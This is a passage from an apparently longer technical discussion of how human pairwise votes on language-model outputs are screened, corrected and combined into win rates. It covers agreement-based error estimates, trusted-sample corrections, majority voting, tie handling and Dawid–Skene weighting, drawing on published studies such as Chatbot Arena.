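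Public voting sites can't test their visitors beforehand, so they depend more on finding suspicious votes afterwards. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a test that compares a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same two models. Suppose 99 people have compared models M and N, and nine of them preferred N. If a new visitor votes for N, that vote gets a p-value, a measure of how unusual it is, of

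$$p=\frac{1+9}{1+99}=0.10$$

The test combines the p-values of all the visitor's votes so far:

$$-2\sum_i \ln p_i$$

Four votes like this one would give a total of 18.4, just above the threshold of 18.2 at the stricter of the two settings that the team tried. The site applies the test at five random points in a visitor's first 100 votes, so that cheats can't plan around it. (As published, the formula gives every vote for the first-listed model a p-value of 1. Someone who kept voting for unpopular models would therefore look suspicious only when those models came second in the list.)

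Chiang and colleagues tried this test on 25 normal visitors and 25 already identified as anomalous, for instance because they had typed "hi" 100 times. At the stricter setting, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them anomalous. It therefore caught 52% of the anomalous visitors and missed 12, many of whom had behaved normally some of the time. The team reports a true positive rate of about 90%, but that figure is the share of flagged visitors who were anomalous.

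A false alarm rate of one in 25 is fairly low, but the test can't distinguish a vandal from a sincere visitor with unusual tastes, since both vote for models that most people reject.

### How exclusions change the win rate

Removing a group of raters who prefer different outputs changes the win rate, whereas removing raters at random would leave it about the same on average. Suppose 80% of applicants choose model X on 60% of items, and the other 20% choose it on only 30%. X's win rate is 54% if everyone votes, but 60% if the second group fails the screening. If that group failed because they weren't reading the outputs, 60% is probably more accurate. But if they failed a language test and the model's users include many people like them, 54% may be the better figure.

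If the same rater cast the dissenting vote on all six split items in the ten-item dataset, the organisers could defend several different results, depending on which rule they chose.

| What the organisers leave out | Percentage agreement | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 63.3% |
| The rater who always dissents | 100% | 70% |
| Either of the other two raters | 40% | 60% |
| The six split items | 100% | 75% |

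Two of these rules produce perfect agreement but different win rates, and neither win rate is necessarily better than the original 63.3%. If the dissenter was careless, 70% is a reasonable estimate of what careful raters prefer, but if the dissenter was the only one who checked the facts, removing that person made the result worse. The 75% describes only the four items on which nobody disagreed.

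A company that makes model X would naturally find the arguments for the last rule persuasive, so organisers should write down their exclusion rules before they see which model the votes favour. They should also publish the win rate with and without the exclusions, and the number of people each rule removed. Readers needn't worry much about the rules if X wins by a similar margin either way, but if it wins only after exclusions, they need to know who was left out and why.

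A screening rule can distort win rates even if it is fixed in advance. In the earlier example, 75% of raters like long answers and one model writes all of them. A rule that removes everyone who usually disagrees with the majority would raise that model's win rate from 75% to 100%.

### Raters who use AI

Most of these checks assume that the person who signed up is doing the judging, which is no longer a safe assumption. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 34% of Prolific participants in a 2025 survey said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. A 2023 estimate was that 30–40% of crowdworkers used them to produce text.

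Both figures concern writing, so the share of people who let an AI choose between two outputs could be quite different. Clicking A or B takes much less work than writing a paragraph, although reading two long answers first is still tedious. Survey participants may also under-report their AI use because many clients forbid it.

An AI system would pass most of the checks above, because it can usually tell a good argument from a spoiled one and can write a plausible reason for its choice. Written reasons have probably lost the most value as a check, since these systems are best at producing fluent text.

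Shared tools could also make agreement look better than it is. Take the earlier case in which each rater independently picks the more popular output 75% of the time and two raters agree 62.5% of the time. Now let 34% of raters copy the verdict of one AI system, which also picks the popular output 75% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same item. Two raters who both use it agree every time, and all other pairs still agree 62.5% of the time:

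$$0.34^2+(1-0.34^2)\times0.625=66.8\%$$

Agreement has risen by more than four percentage points, although nobody's votes have become more accurate. The effect on the win rate could be larger. If people were evenly divided between two models and the AI system always chose the same one, perhaps for its style, that model would win 67% of the votes.

Organisers can discourage people from using AI by disabling copy and paste, showing the prompt as an image, or asking them not to use it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* reports that such measures reduce AI use but don't eliminate it. Gienapp and colleagues hired 34 people to write answers for another part of their project. They saved each person's text every 300 milliseconds and watched accelerated replays, looking for sudden jumps in length or a lack of typing errors. They had 86 answers rewritten because of spam or signs of writing tools,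 and ended up with 903 answers.

A pairwise comparison leaves much less to inspect, because a rater who consulted an AI system on another device submits the same kind of click as one who didn't. Removing the raters who disagree most would be especially harmful here, because those who copied the AI system's choices would agree with each other, and the raters removed would tend to be those who had read the outputs themselves.

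## How rater error pulls a win rate towards 50%

If model X gives the better answer on 80% of items, raters have four times as many chances to wrongly vote against it as to wrongly vote for it. Random mistakes therefore pull its measured win rate towards 50%.

A simple derivation shows by how much. Assume that every item has one better output, that there are no ties, and that each rater independently picks the worse output with probability $e$. Let $t$ be the true win rate, the share of items on which X's output is better. X gets the correct votes on those items and the mistaken votes on the rest, so its observed win rate is on average

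$$w=t(1-e)+(1-t)e=0.5+(1-2e)(t-0.5)$$

With a true win rate of 80% and an error rate of 20%, X gets 64% of all votes from correct judgements and 4% from mistakes, or 68% in total. Its lead over 50% shrinks from 30 points to 18. As long as raters are right more than half the time, these errors shrink the lead but don't reverse it on average.

### Estimating the shrinkage from agreement

Organisers rarely know $e$, but on the same assumptions they can work it out from percentage agreement. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is $a=(1-e)^2+e^2$, which rearranges to

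$$(1-2e)^2=2a-1$$

Rater error therefore multiplies the lead over 50% by $\sqrt{2a-1}$. In a large sample, this factor is the square root of alpha if the analyst labels votes by position.

| Two raters agree | Implied error rate | Lead is multiplied by | A true 80% looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.89 | 77% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.77 | 73% |
| 73% | 16% | 0.68 | 70% |
| 66% | 22% | 0.57 | 67% |
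| 60% | 28% | 0.45 | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

OpenAI's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time when they compared summaries, which gives a factor of 0.68. AlpacaFarm's 66% is the agreement between one rater and a majority of others, which corresponds to about 62% between two individual raters, or a factor of 0.48.

*Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014), a paper on combining crowdworkers' labels, generalizes this reasoning. In its "one-coin model", each rater has a separate accuracy, which the method first estimates from how often pairs of raters agree. With two possible answers and equally accurate raters, this initial estimate reduces to the formula above.

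In the ten-item dataset, raters agree 60% of the time and X has 63.3% of the votes. If all the disagreement came from random error, X's true win rate would be about 80%. Ten items are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the size of the adjustment shows how much the estimated win rate depends on assumptions about why raters disagree.

### Unequal raters, shared mistakes and hard items

Differences in accuracy between raters matter fairly little. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time and all vote on every item. The average pair agrees 62.7% of the time, so the formula gives a factor of 0.50, while the real factor is 0.53. The two factors are equal if the organisers draw each item's raters at random from a large pool.

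Real groups contain weaker or more unusual raters. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* excluded one of its six raters because that person's agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the rest. On public sites, some visitors may vote at random, which Zhao, Rush and Goyal call apathetic voting. If 10% of votes are split evenly at random and the rest are correct, a true win rate of 80% becomes 77%.

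Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. The Dawid–Skene model, a standard method from 1979 for estimating true labels from several people's answers, also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and says that it simplifies reality.

Henkel and Hills's raters often made the same mistakes, so the formula would greatly underestimate their error rate. Their alpha of 0.80 on comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one would imply an error rate of about 5%, but they were wrong 14% of the time.

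Error rates also vary between items, since similar outputs are harder to tell apart. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), which simulates people comparing texts for media bias, criticises earlier simulations for using a fixed error rate of 10%. In its own simulations, raters make more mistakes as the two texts get closer.

Suppose raters are always right on half the items and guess at random on the other half, and X's output is better on 80% of the items in each half. Raters agree 75% of the time, so the formula predicts an observed win rate of 71%. The actual figure is 65%, because the easy items raise agreement but don't offset the votes X loses on the hard ones. Uneven difficulty, like shared mistakes, therefore makes the formula underestimate the shrinkage.

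### When the votes are real preferences

All of this assumes that every item has a right answer. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training AI judges to predict how people's votes will split, instead defines the truth about an item as the probability that a randomly chosen member of some population would prefer one output over the other. Under this definition, a 60–40 split can be the correct answer, and a judge that reports only the winner loses information.

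Suppose 60% of people prefer X's output on every item and everyone votes honestly. Two raters then agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. But X's vote share is 60%, which matches people's preferences and needs no correction.

An analyst who blamed the disagreement on error would greatly overstate X's win rate. At 52% agreement the formula gives a factor of 0.2, so the analyst would multiply X's ten-point lead by five and report a win rate of 100%.

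Most evaluations probably contain both differences in taste and slips. Slips with probability $e$ multiply the lead by $1-2e$, whether or not raters differ in taste. But differences in taste also lower agreement, so $\sqrt{2a-1}$ overstates the shrinkage. If the slips are independent, equally common on every item and equally likely to hurt either model, the true win rate must lie between the observed figure and the one corrected with $\sqrt{2a-1}$.

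For an observed win rate of 60%, this range is 60% to 65% if raters agree 73% of the time, but 60% to 100% if they agree only 52% of the time. In the ten-item dataset, it is 63% to 80%. When agreement is low, rater error could have shrunk the lead much more, though the observed figure could still be right. Narrowing the range requires other evidence, such as retests or a close reading of the disputed items.

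### The Chatbot Arena relabelling study

Chiang and colleagues compared ordinary users' votes with those of more careful judges. They randomly selected 160 battles (the site's name for comparisons) between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Experts, all graduate students at Berkeley, then judged the answers without seeing the models' names. They checked facts with search engines and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

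| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, users | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| Users agree with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Users agree with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |

All four win rates from experts are further from 50% than those from users. Random errors by users would produce this pattern, and Chiang and colleagues think that users sometimes made mistakes or overlooked false statements. They attribute most of the disagreement between the experts to prompts without a right answer. In one battle, a user pasted in a multiple-choice question about plants. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama-2-13B gave the same option with several sentences of explanation.

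Battles like that one also suggest a different reason for the gap. The users wrote the prompts and knew what they wanted, while the experts had instructions to check facts. If users cared more than the experts about a friendly explanation, they would have voted for the weaker model more often without making any mistakes. The sample is also small, and even with 160 battles per opponent, the users' 81.2% would have a margin of error of about six points.

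The agreement figures don't fit the simple error model especially well. If users and experts all made independent, even-handed errors, the users' lead should be the experts' lead multiplied by

$$\frac{2a_{UE}-1}{2a_{EE}-1}$$

where $a_{UE}$ is the average agreement between users and experts, and $a_{EE}$ is the agreement between the two experts. This derivation predicts that users would give GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 74% against Llama-2-13B and 85% against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The actual figures were 81.2% and 76.3%, so there was less shrinkage than predicted in one contest and more in the other. Chance or the treatment of ties could explain some of this.

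The 72.8% agreement is also about what chance would produce. Users chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B about 81% of the time, and the first expert did so about 89% of the time. At those rates, their votes would have matched about 75% of the time even if they had been statistically independent.

Surge AI, which sells human ratings and has its own leaderboard, judged Arena votes much more harshly. It disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it looked at, but doesn't explain how it chose or judged them. Random mistakes can't easily explain a figure this high, because even users who tossed coins would match a fixed set of right answers about half the time. Surge AI may have picked unusually bad votes or counted ties as disagreements, or users may have consistently preferred responses that it considered worse.

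### Errors that favour one model

In one of Surge AI's examples, a rater voted for an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI thinks the answer won because it sounded more confident. If one model writes most of the confident or long answers, mistakes like this will push its win rate upwards rather than towards 50%.

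Suppose X and Y each give the better answer on half the items, and X sounds more confident. Raters recognise X's better answers 90% of the time but Y's only 70% of the time. X then gets 60% of the votes:

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3=0.60$$

More votes can't fix this. With thousands of votes, the confidence interval would narrow around 60%, although the correct figure is 50%. The agreement rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, since two of these raters would agree 70% of the time, which is fairly ordinary. At these error rates, mistakes pull X's win rate towards 75% instead of 50%, so only a true win rate of 75% would be measured correctly.

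The bias depends on the difference between errors in the two directions, not on their total. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge checked whether items that AI systems had recommended existed in a catalogue. The judge made 24 mistakes, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other. Most of them cancelled out, so the estimated rate was off by only four percentage points.

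There is good evidence that crowdworkers' errors can be one-sided. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used instructions to make models sound more or less assertive. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Similarly, Wu and Aji's crowdworkers preferred long answers with several major errors to short correct ones.

Expertise doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 blind comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored each answer for harmlessness and accuracy. Length, clarity and completeness explained the clinicians' votes slightly better than those safety scores did. This isn't proof of error, because clarity and completeness are real merits. But the model with the highest preference score, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings,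 compared with 5.0% for third-placed DeepSeek-Chat. (The models didn't all answer the same mix of questions, so the comparison is rough.)

Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a vote whenever the clinician scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. That is reasonable for a ranking meant to reflect safety, but less clearly right for a ranking of overall quality, since a clinician might prefer a slightly less accurate answer that covers much more of the question.

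### Correcting a win rate with a trusted sample

Organisers can measure errors in each direction if experts judge some of the same items. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, worked out the correction for AI judges, but the algebra is the same for crowdworkers. Let $q_X$ be the share of votes for X on items where the experts prefer X, and $q_Y$ the share for Y on items where they prefer Y. The estimated true win rate is then

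$$\hat t=\frac{w+q_Y-1}{q_X+q_Y-1}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic method for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. It was first used in medical screening.

Suppose experts judge 100 items and prefer X on 70 of them and Y on 30. The crowd's votes agree with the experts on 56 of the 70 and 21 of the 30, so $q_X$ is 0.8 and $q_Y$ is 0.7. If X gets 65% of the votes in the full dataset, the corrected win rate is (0.65 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.7 − 1), or 70%.

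Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this method on Chatbot Arena data in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They treated users' votes as the truth and tried to recover six models' win rates from the verdicts of an AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini. In each of 100 trials, they used a random 10% of the human votes to measure the judge's errors and the other 90% to check the result. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

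The intervals are wide because the formula divides by $q_X+q_Y-1$, which magnifies any uncertainty in the numerator. In the example with 100 expert judgements, the corrected 70% has a margin of error of about 16 points, even with unlimited crowd votes. The experts' own result, 70 out of 100, has a margin of only nine points, so the organisers would do better to discard the crowd's votes and report the experts' result.

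Lee and colleagues found the same problem with all seven AI judges they tried on the Arena data. Their theory shows that a judge that is equally accurate in both directions must be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected figure can be more precise than one based on the human labels alone.

A method called PPI++ makes better use of both sources. It starts from the experts' win rate and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the crowd's win rate on the full dataset and on the experts' sample. The fraction is smaller when the crowd's votes are less predictive of the experts' votes. In the example, the best fraction would reduce the margin of error from nine points to about eight.

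### When correction makes matters worse

A correction based on very few trusted labels can produce impossible rates. In the study of AI recommenders, one catalogue had only three labelled examples of items that weren't in it, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero.

Reusing error rates from another comparison saves expert time, but Gao and colleagues got mixed results from it. They used human labels from a different pair of models with a similar observed win rate. On a dataset of news summaries, the average error of the estimated win rates fell from 16.7 percentage points to about 11. On HANNA, a dataset of short stories, it rose from 7.9 points to between 8.1 and 12.9, depending on the method.

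They also tried inferring the judges' accuracy mainly from the pattern of their verdicts, without any human labels. This has the same weakness as estimating error from agreement, since judges with the same bias will look accurate. The method helped slightly on some datasets, but on MT-Bench it increased the average error from 16.2 points to 19.0.

An error rate measured on one pair of models doesn't transfer well to another, because it depends on which models are compared. With one set of instructions, Gemini 1.0 Pro matched human preferences 78% of the time when people preferred one model's output, but only 53% when they preferred the other's. Gao and colleagues suggest that the better output is easy for judges to identify when it comes from the generally better model, and harder when it comes from the other.

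*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Gemma 3 12B beat Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 percentage points on biology questions with known answers, but an AI judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the shared correction magnified the resulting gap in scores. PPI++ with separate labels for each model identified the right winner but put Gemma's lead at about 14 points.

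Fiedler points out that raw win rates have the same bias as these scores for single answers. He recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model and making weaker claims if accuracy is low or differs much between models. For a crowd's win rate, that would mean checking whether raters recognise the better answer about as often when it is X's as when it is Y's.

No version of the correction shows whether the experts are the right standard. If the crowd likes short answers and the experts like thorough ones, the crowd's preferences will be counted as errors in $q_X$ and $q_Y$, and the corrected figure will estimate what experts prefer. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool probably wants that estimate. For a chatbot that millions of people will use to plan dinner, the uncorrected figure may well be a better estimate of what users prefer.

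## How majority voting and the treatment of ties change a win rate

The ten-item dataset supports at least three different win rates for model X, depending on how the organisers combine the votes.

| Calculation | X's win rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 63.3% | How often a randomly picked rater preferred X on a randomly picked item |
| Majority | 70% | The share of items on which most of the three raters preferred X |
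| Unanimous items only | 75% | X's share of the four items on which nobody disagreed |

The votes are the same, but majority voting rounds X's share of the votes on each item up to one or down to zero. X had two of the three votes on each of items 4 to 7 and gets full credit for them, so it gains a third of an item on each. It had one vote on each of items 8 and 9 and gets no credit, so it loses a third of an item on each. The net gain is two-thirds of an item out of ten, or 6.7 percentage points.

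Majority voting usually moves a win rate away from 50%, but it can also change the winner. Suppose X wins six items by two votes to one and loses the other four by three votes to none. X then has only 12 of the 30 votes, or 40%, but a majority win rate of 60%, because majority voting gives a narrow result the same weight as a unanimous one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single juror. If jurors vote independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is right more often than one juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, larger juries do worse.

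If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three raters is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and a majority vote of five is right 94.2% of the time.

How majority voting changes a win rate depends on whether raters disagree because of error or taste. The following derivation assumes an odd number of independent votes per item and no ties. In the error column, X's output is better on 80% of items, and each vote has a 20% chance of being wrong. In the preference column, on every item, 60% of people prefer X's output.

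| Votes per item | Majority win rate, error | Majority win rate, preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 60% |
| 3 | 74% | 65% |
| 5 | 77% | 68% |
| Very many | 80% | 100% |

If raters disagree because they make mistakes, adding raters brings the majority-vote result closer to the true 80%, while the vote share stays at 68%. If they disagree because their tastes differ, the vote share is accurate however many raters vote, and majority voting overstates X's lead more as raters are added. The 100% correctly shows that most people prefer X on every item, but anyone who took it to mean that users always prefer X would be wrong 40% of the time.

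Panel size therefore matters when comparing published win rates. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* used the majority of three votes per item, so its win rates aren't directly comparable with those from a study that collected one vote per item, even if the raters and models were the same.

The rise from 63.3% to 70% in the ten-item dataset doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. If all the disagreement is error, the 60% agreement rate implies that majority votes of three raters should give X a win rate of about 69%. If 63.3% of people prefer X on every item, those votes should give X about 70%.

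Even when every item has a right answer, majority voting only helps on items where most raters would get it right. If raters are always right on half the items and guess on the rest, a true win rate of 80% is measured as 65%, whether one rater judges each item or any odd number of raters vote. On items where most raters make the same mistake, voting makes the result less accurate. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one about 58% of the time. The majority in a group of three such raters would choose it 62% of the time, and the majority in a very large group would always choose it.

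Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, object to majority voting on subjective questions because it always discards the votes of whoever holds the less popular view, rather than a random sample. They study labelling single items, such as whether a comment is toxic, and recommend pairwise comparison instead. But taking a majority within each pairwise comparison has the same problem. In the ten-item dataset, it discards six of the 30 votes, four of them for Y.

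### Majorities of three in OpenAI's summary comparisons

In OpenAI's early work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues had enough shared comparisons in part of their training data to combine three raters' votes. The most common answer among the three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single raters.

If the researchers were always right and the raters made independent errors, the jury theorem would predict that a majority of three raters agrees with a researcher 81% of the time. But the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time. Single raters agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, so they must have been right about 82% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%.

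The 73% comes from a different subset and has a standard error of four percentage points, but moving it by that much in either direction only changes the prediction to 77% or 79%.

This is a good fit, but it isn't evidence that voting recovered a correct answer. Suppose no summary is objectively better, and 83% of people, researchers included, prefer the more popular one in each pair. Two people will then agree 72% of the time, and one person will agree with the majority of three others 78% of the time. A majority predicts another person's vote better than a single vote does, whether that person has good judgement or just common tastes.

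### Half a win, no vote or a forced choice

Ties give organisers another choice to make. Counting each tie as half a win pulls the win rate towards 50%, while leaving ties out does not. If a share $T$ of votes are ties, the two results are related by

$$\text{lead with half credit}=(1-T)\times\text{lead with ties left out}$$

where the lead is the distance from 50%. HUMAINE's participants called a tie 10% of the time on the overall winner and 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. A model that won 60% of the decisive votes on both questions would score 59% on the first and 53.5% on the second with half credit.

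Counting a tie as half a win for each model seems best for estimating how much the choice of model matters, because a tie is evidence that it matters little. Leaving ties out is reasonable for finding out which model people prefer when they have a preference, as long as the tie rate appears next to the result. A 60% win rate among the few people who noticed a difference is a much weaker reason to switch models than a 60% win rate among everyone.

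In a forced choice, raters can't report a tie even when they see no difference between the outputs. If they then pick at random, the win rate will be the same on average as if each tie counted as half a win for each model, but noisier. They might instead choose the longer output, or the one with neater headings, and one model could win many of these votes for a trivial reason.

Majority voting needs a rule for ties when the number of raters is even. With four raters, as in MultiPref, an item can split two against two. If 60% of people prefer model X's output on every item, about 35% of items will split this way. Counting each split item as half a win for each model gives X an average win rate of 65%, the same as with three raters. Dropping the split items raises it to 73%.

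When raters can choose X, Y or a tie, even an odd number of raters may not produce a majority. If three raters each give a different answer, the organisers can record a tie or drop the item. Recording a tie is usually better, because dropping the item removes evidence that the contest was close.

Frequent ties can also reverse the usual effect of majority voting. Suppose that on every item 60% of raters call a tie and the other 40% prefer X. If each tie counts as half a vote for X, X's vote share is 70%. But a very large panel's most common answer would always be a tie, so X's majority win rate would be 50%.

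### Ties in the Aya evaluations

People and AI judges may use the tie option at quite different rates. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) describe a language model for 101 languages from Cohere's research lab. Professional human annotators and GPT-4 judged it against mT0, an earlier multilingual model, and mT0x, the researchers' own variant of mT0 that also covers 101 languages.

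Human annotators preferred Aya 77% of the time against both mT0 and mT0x, while GPT-4 preferred it 87% of the time against mT0 and 86% against mT0x. The annotators called a tie in 15% of comparisons on average, and GPT-4 in only 3%. The annotators were told to use ties sparingly, but argued that "both bad" was the right verdict when both outputs were wrong in different ways.

The published win rates probably count only outright wins, judging from how the paper reports its other results. If so, counting each tie as half a win would raise the human raters' figure to about 84.5% and GPT-4's to about 88%. The gap between them would shrink from nine or ten percentage points to three or four. This comparison is rough because people judged seven languages and GPT-4 judged ten.

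Ties probably don't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 sometimes preferred Aya outputs that contained severe errors, even when the annotators had chosen the other model or a tie. Aya also wrote much longer answers than mT0 (310 characters on average, compared with 49), and Üstün and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 somewhat favoured longer answers.

The team also compared Aya with Aya Safe, a version trained to refuse harmful requests, on 200 ordinary prompts. People preferred Aya 36% of the time, preferred Aya Safe 28% and called a tie 36%. GPT-4's figures were 50%, 38% and 12%. These averages give Aya the following win rates under four ways of counting ties.

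| How ties count | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| As losses for Aya | 36% | 50% |
| As half a win | 54% | 56% |
| Left out | 56% | 57% |
| As wins for Aya | 72% | 62% |

People and GPT-4 appear to disagree about Aya's win rate by 14 percentage points if only outright wins count, but by two points or less if ties count as half a win or are left out. They favoured Aya by about the same amount and differed mainly in how often they picked a winner.

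### Winner-takes-all conversations

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) computed several win rates from the same judgements in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. Crowdworkers chatted with what looked like a single chatbot. At each of the chatbot's six turns, they saw one response from each of two models and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that response.

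The team left out the first turn, which was often just a greeting, and combined the other five in three ways. If a model won $x$ turns of a conversation and lost $y$, its linear score was $x/(x+y)$ and its squared score was $x^2/(x^2+y^2)$. Under winner-takes-all, it got full credit for the conversation if it won more turns than it lost. A model that won three turns and lost two would score 60%, 69% or 100%, respectively.

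The table shows how often people preferred BlenderBot3B, a Facebook chatbot, to three other models.

| Opponent | Linear | Squared | Winner-takes-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without training on dialogue | 82% | 88% | 93% |
| Same model with no minimum response length | 67% | 72% | 74% |
| Much smaller model | 52% | 53% | 49% |

With the first turn included, the linear figure in the second row was 63%, so the same study could have reported anything from 63% to 74%. In the last row, BlenderBot3B came out slightly behind under winner-takes-all, but that reversal is probably noise. The comparisons averaged about 230 votes each, or fewer than 40 conversations, so a winner-takes-all score near 50% has a standard error of about eight points.

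Each conversation combines one person's votes on different turns, not several people's votes on the same item. The arithmetic is similar, but the votes are less independent, because each choice affects what comes next and a person who likes one chatbot's style will tend to choose it throughout. Their fifth vote therefore adds less information than a vote from someone new. If the turns had been independent, winner-takes-all would have given about 96%, 80% and 54%, all higher than the actual figures.

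Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot3B to be better, so they treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method and therefore used winner-takes-all when they compared this design with others. That is reasonable for detecting a known difference, but a higher win rate isn't necessarily a more accurate estimate of how often people prefer a response.

### How Dawid–Skene weighs votes

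A simple majority gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. The Dawid–Skene method tries to work out which is which from the votes alone:

1. Give every item a provisional label, usually the majority's choice.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they gave each answer on items with each provisional label. This shows not only how many mistakes they seem to make but which kind, such as calling a tie when Y is better.
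3. Use these error patterns, and the overall frequency of each label, to recalculate the probability of every label for every item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, now using the probabilities, until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method has concluded that Ana is right 90% of the time and that Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. X and Y are equally likely to be better beforehand. Ana votes for X, and Ben and Carl vote for Y. The probability that X is better is then

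$$\frac{0.9\times0.4\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4\times0.4+0.1\times0.6\times0.6}=80\%$$

A majority would have given the item to Y.

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, applied both methods to 60 pairs of survey answers. Two of the researchers and two assistants judged which answer in each pair expressed more fear or worry about immigration, or called a tie. The pairs were difficult because the team had chosen ones that an AI model's scores and earlier human comparisons ranked in opposite orders. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41.

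| Method | First text | Second text | Tie | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 21 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| Dawid–Skene | 29 | 17 | 14 | 0 |

If one model had written all the first texts, its win rate, counting each tie as half a win, would have been 50% by majority vote (excluding the five unlabelled pairs) and 60% by Dawid–Skene. Those five pairs can't explain the whole difference, because the first text gained eight wins. On one pair, two people called a tie, one chose the first text and one chose the second. Dawid–Skene labelled that pair a win for the first text, though with considerable uncertainty.

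It is hard to know whether the 60% would have been an improvement, because with three possible answers Dawid–Skene has to estimate six error rates for each person, here from only 60 votes. The choice of method hardly affected Licht and colleagues' result. The AI model's scores matched the annotators' majority vote in 41 of the 42 pairs that had a majority winner, and the result with Dawid–Skene was similar.

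### Partial credit and rater-weighted scores

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, estimate labels and error patterns in much the same way, but keep the probabilities instead of converting them to firm labels. If X has an 80% chance of being better on an item, it gets 0.8 of a win. They object to majority voting mainly because one missing rater can change the result on any item decided by a single vote. Six items in the ten-item dataset are decided by a single vote.

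Partial credit makes the score change less abruptly, but the 0.8 is the estimated probability that X is better, not the share of people who prefer X. If 60 of 100 raters choose X, and the method treats each rater as right 60% of the time, X gets more than 0.999 of a win. With enough honest raters, this approach exaggerates differences in taste just as majority voting does.

*AGORA* (2026), which combines scores from AI judges, also criticizes Dawid–Skene for assuming that items fall into a few classes, which is wrong if quality varies continuously. In that case, even a very large number of items doesn't guarantee that Dawid–Skene will be more accurate than a simple average.

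Dawid–Skene also needs several votes on at least some items, which Chatbot Arena doesn't normally have. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, get around this by checking each rater's votes against the models' overall scores. They estimate a score $R$ for every model and an ability $\theta$ for every rater at the same time. The probability that rater $k$ prefers model $i$ to model $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_k(R_i-R_j)}}$$

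If the first model's score is one point higher than the second's, a rater with an ability of 2 chooses the first model 88% of the time, and a rater with an ability of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. A rater with an ability of 0 chooses at random, and a rater with a negative ability usually chooses the lower-scoring model. Reversing the sign of every score and every ability would fit the votes equally well, so the method must also assume that most raters are responsible.

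Liu and colleagues tried accounting for rater ability in 33,000 early Chatbot Arena votes. They excluded anyone with fewer than 50 votes, which left only 42 raters and 4,321 votes. Adding rater ability improved predictions of the votes slightly, from 0.750 to 0.758 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The uncertainty in each figure was about 0.007, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. In simulations where the team randomized or reversed some raters' votes, the method identified those raters with about 90% accuracy, but such votes are probably easier to detect than ordinary carelessness.

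### Unreliable raters and principled minorities

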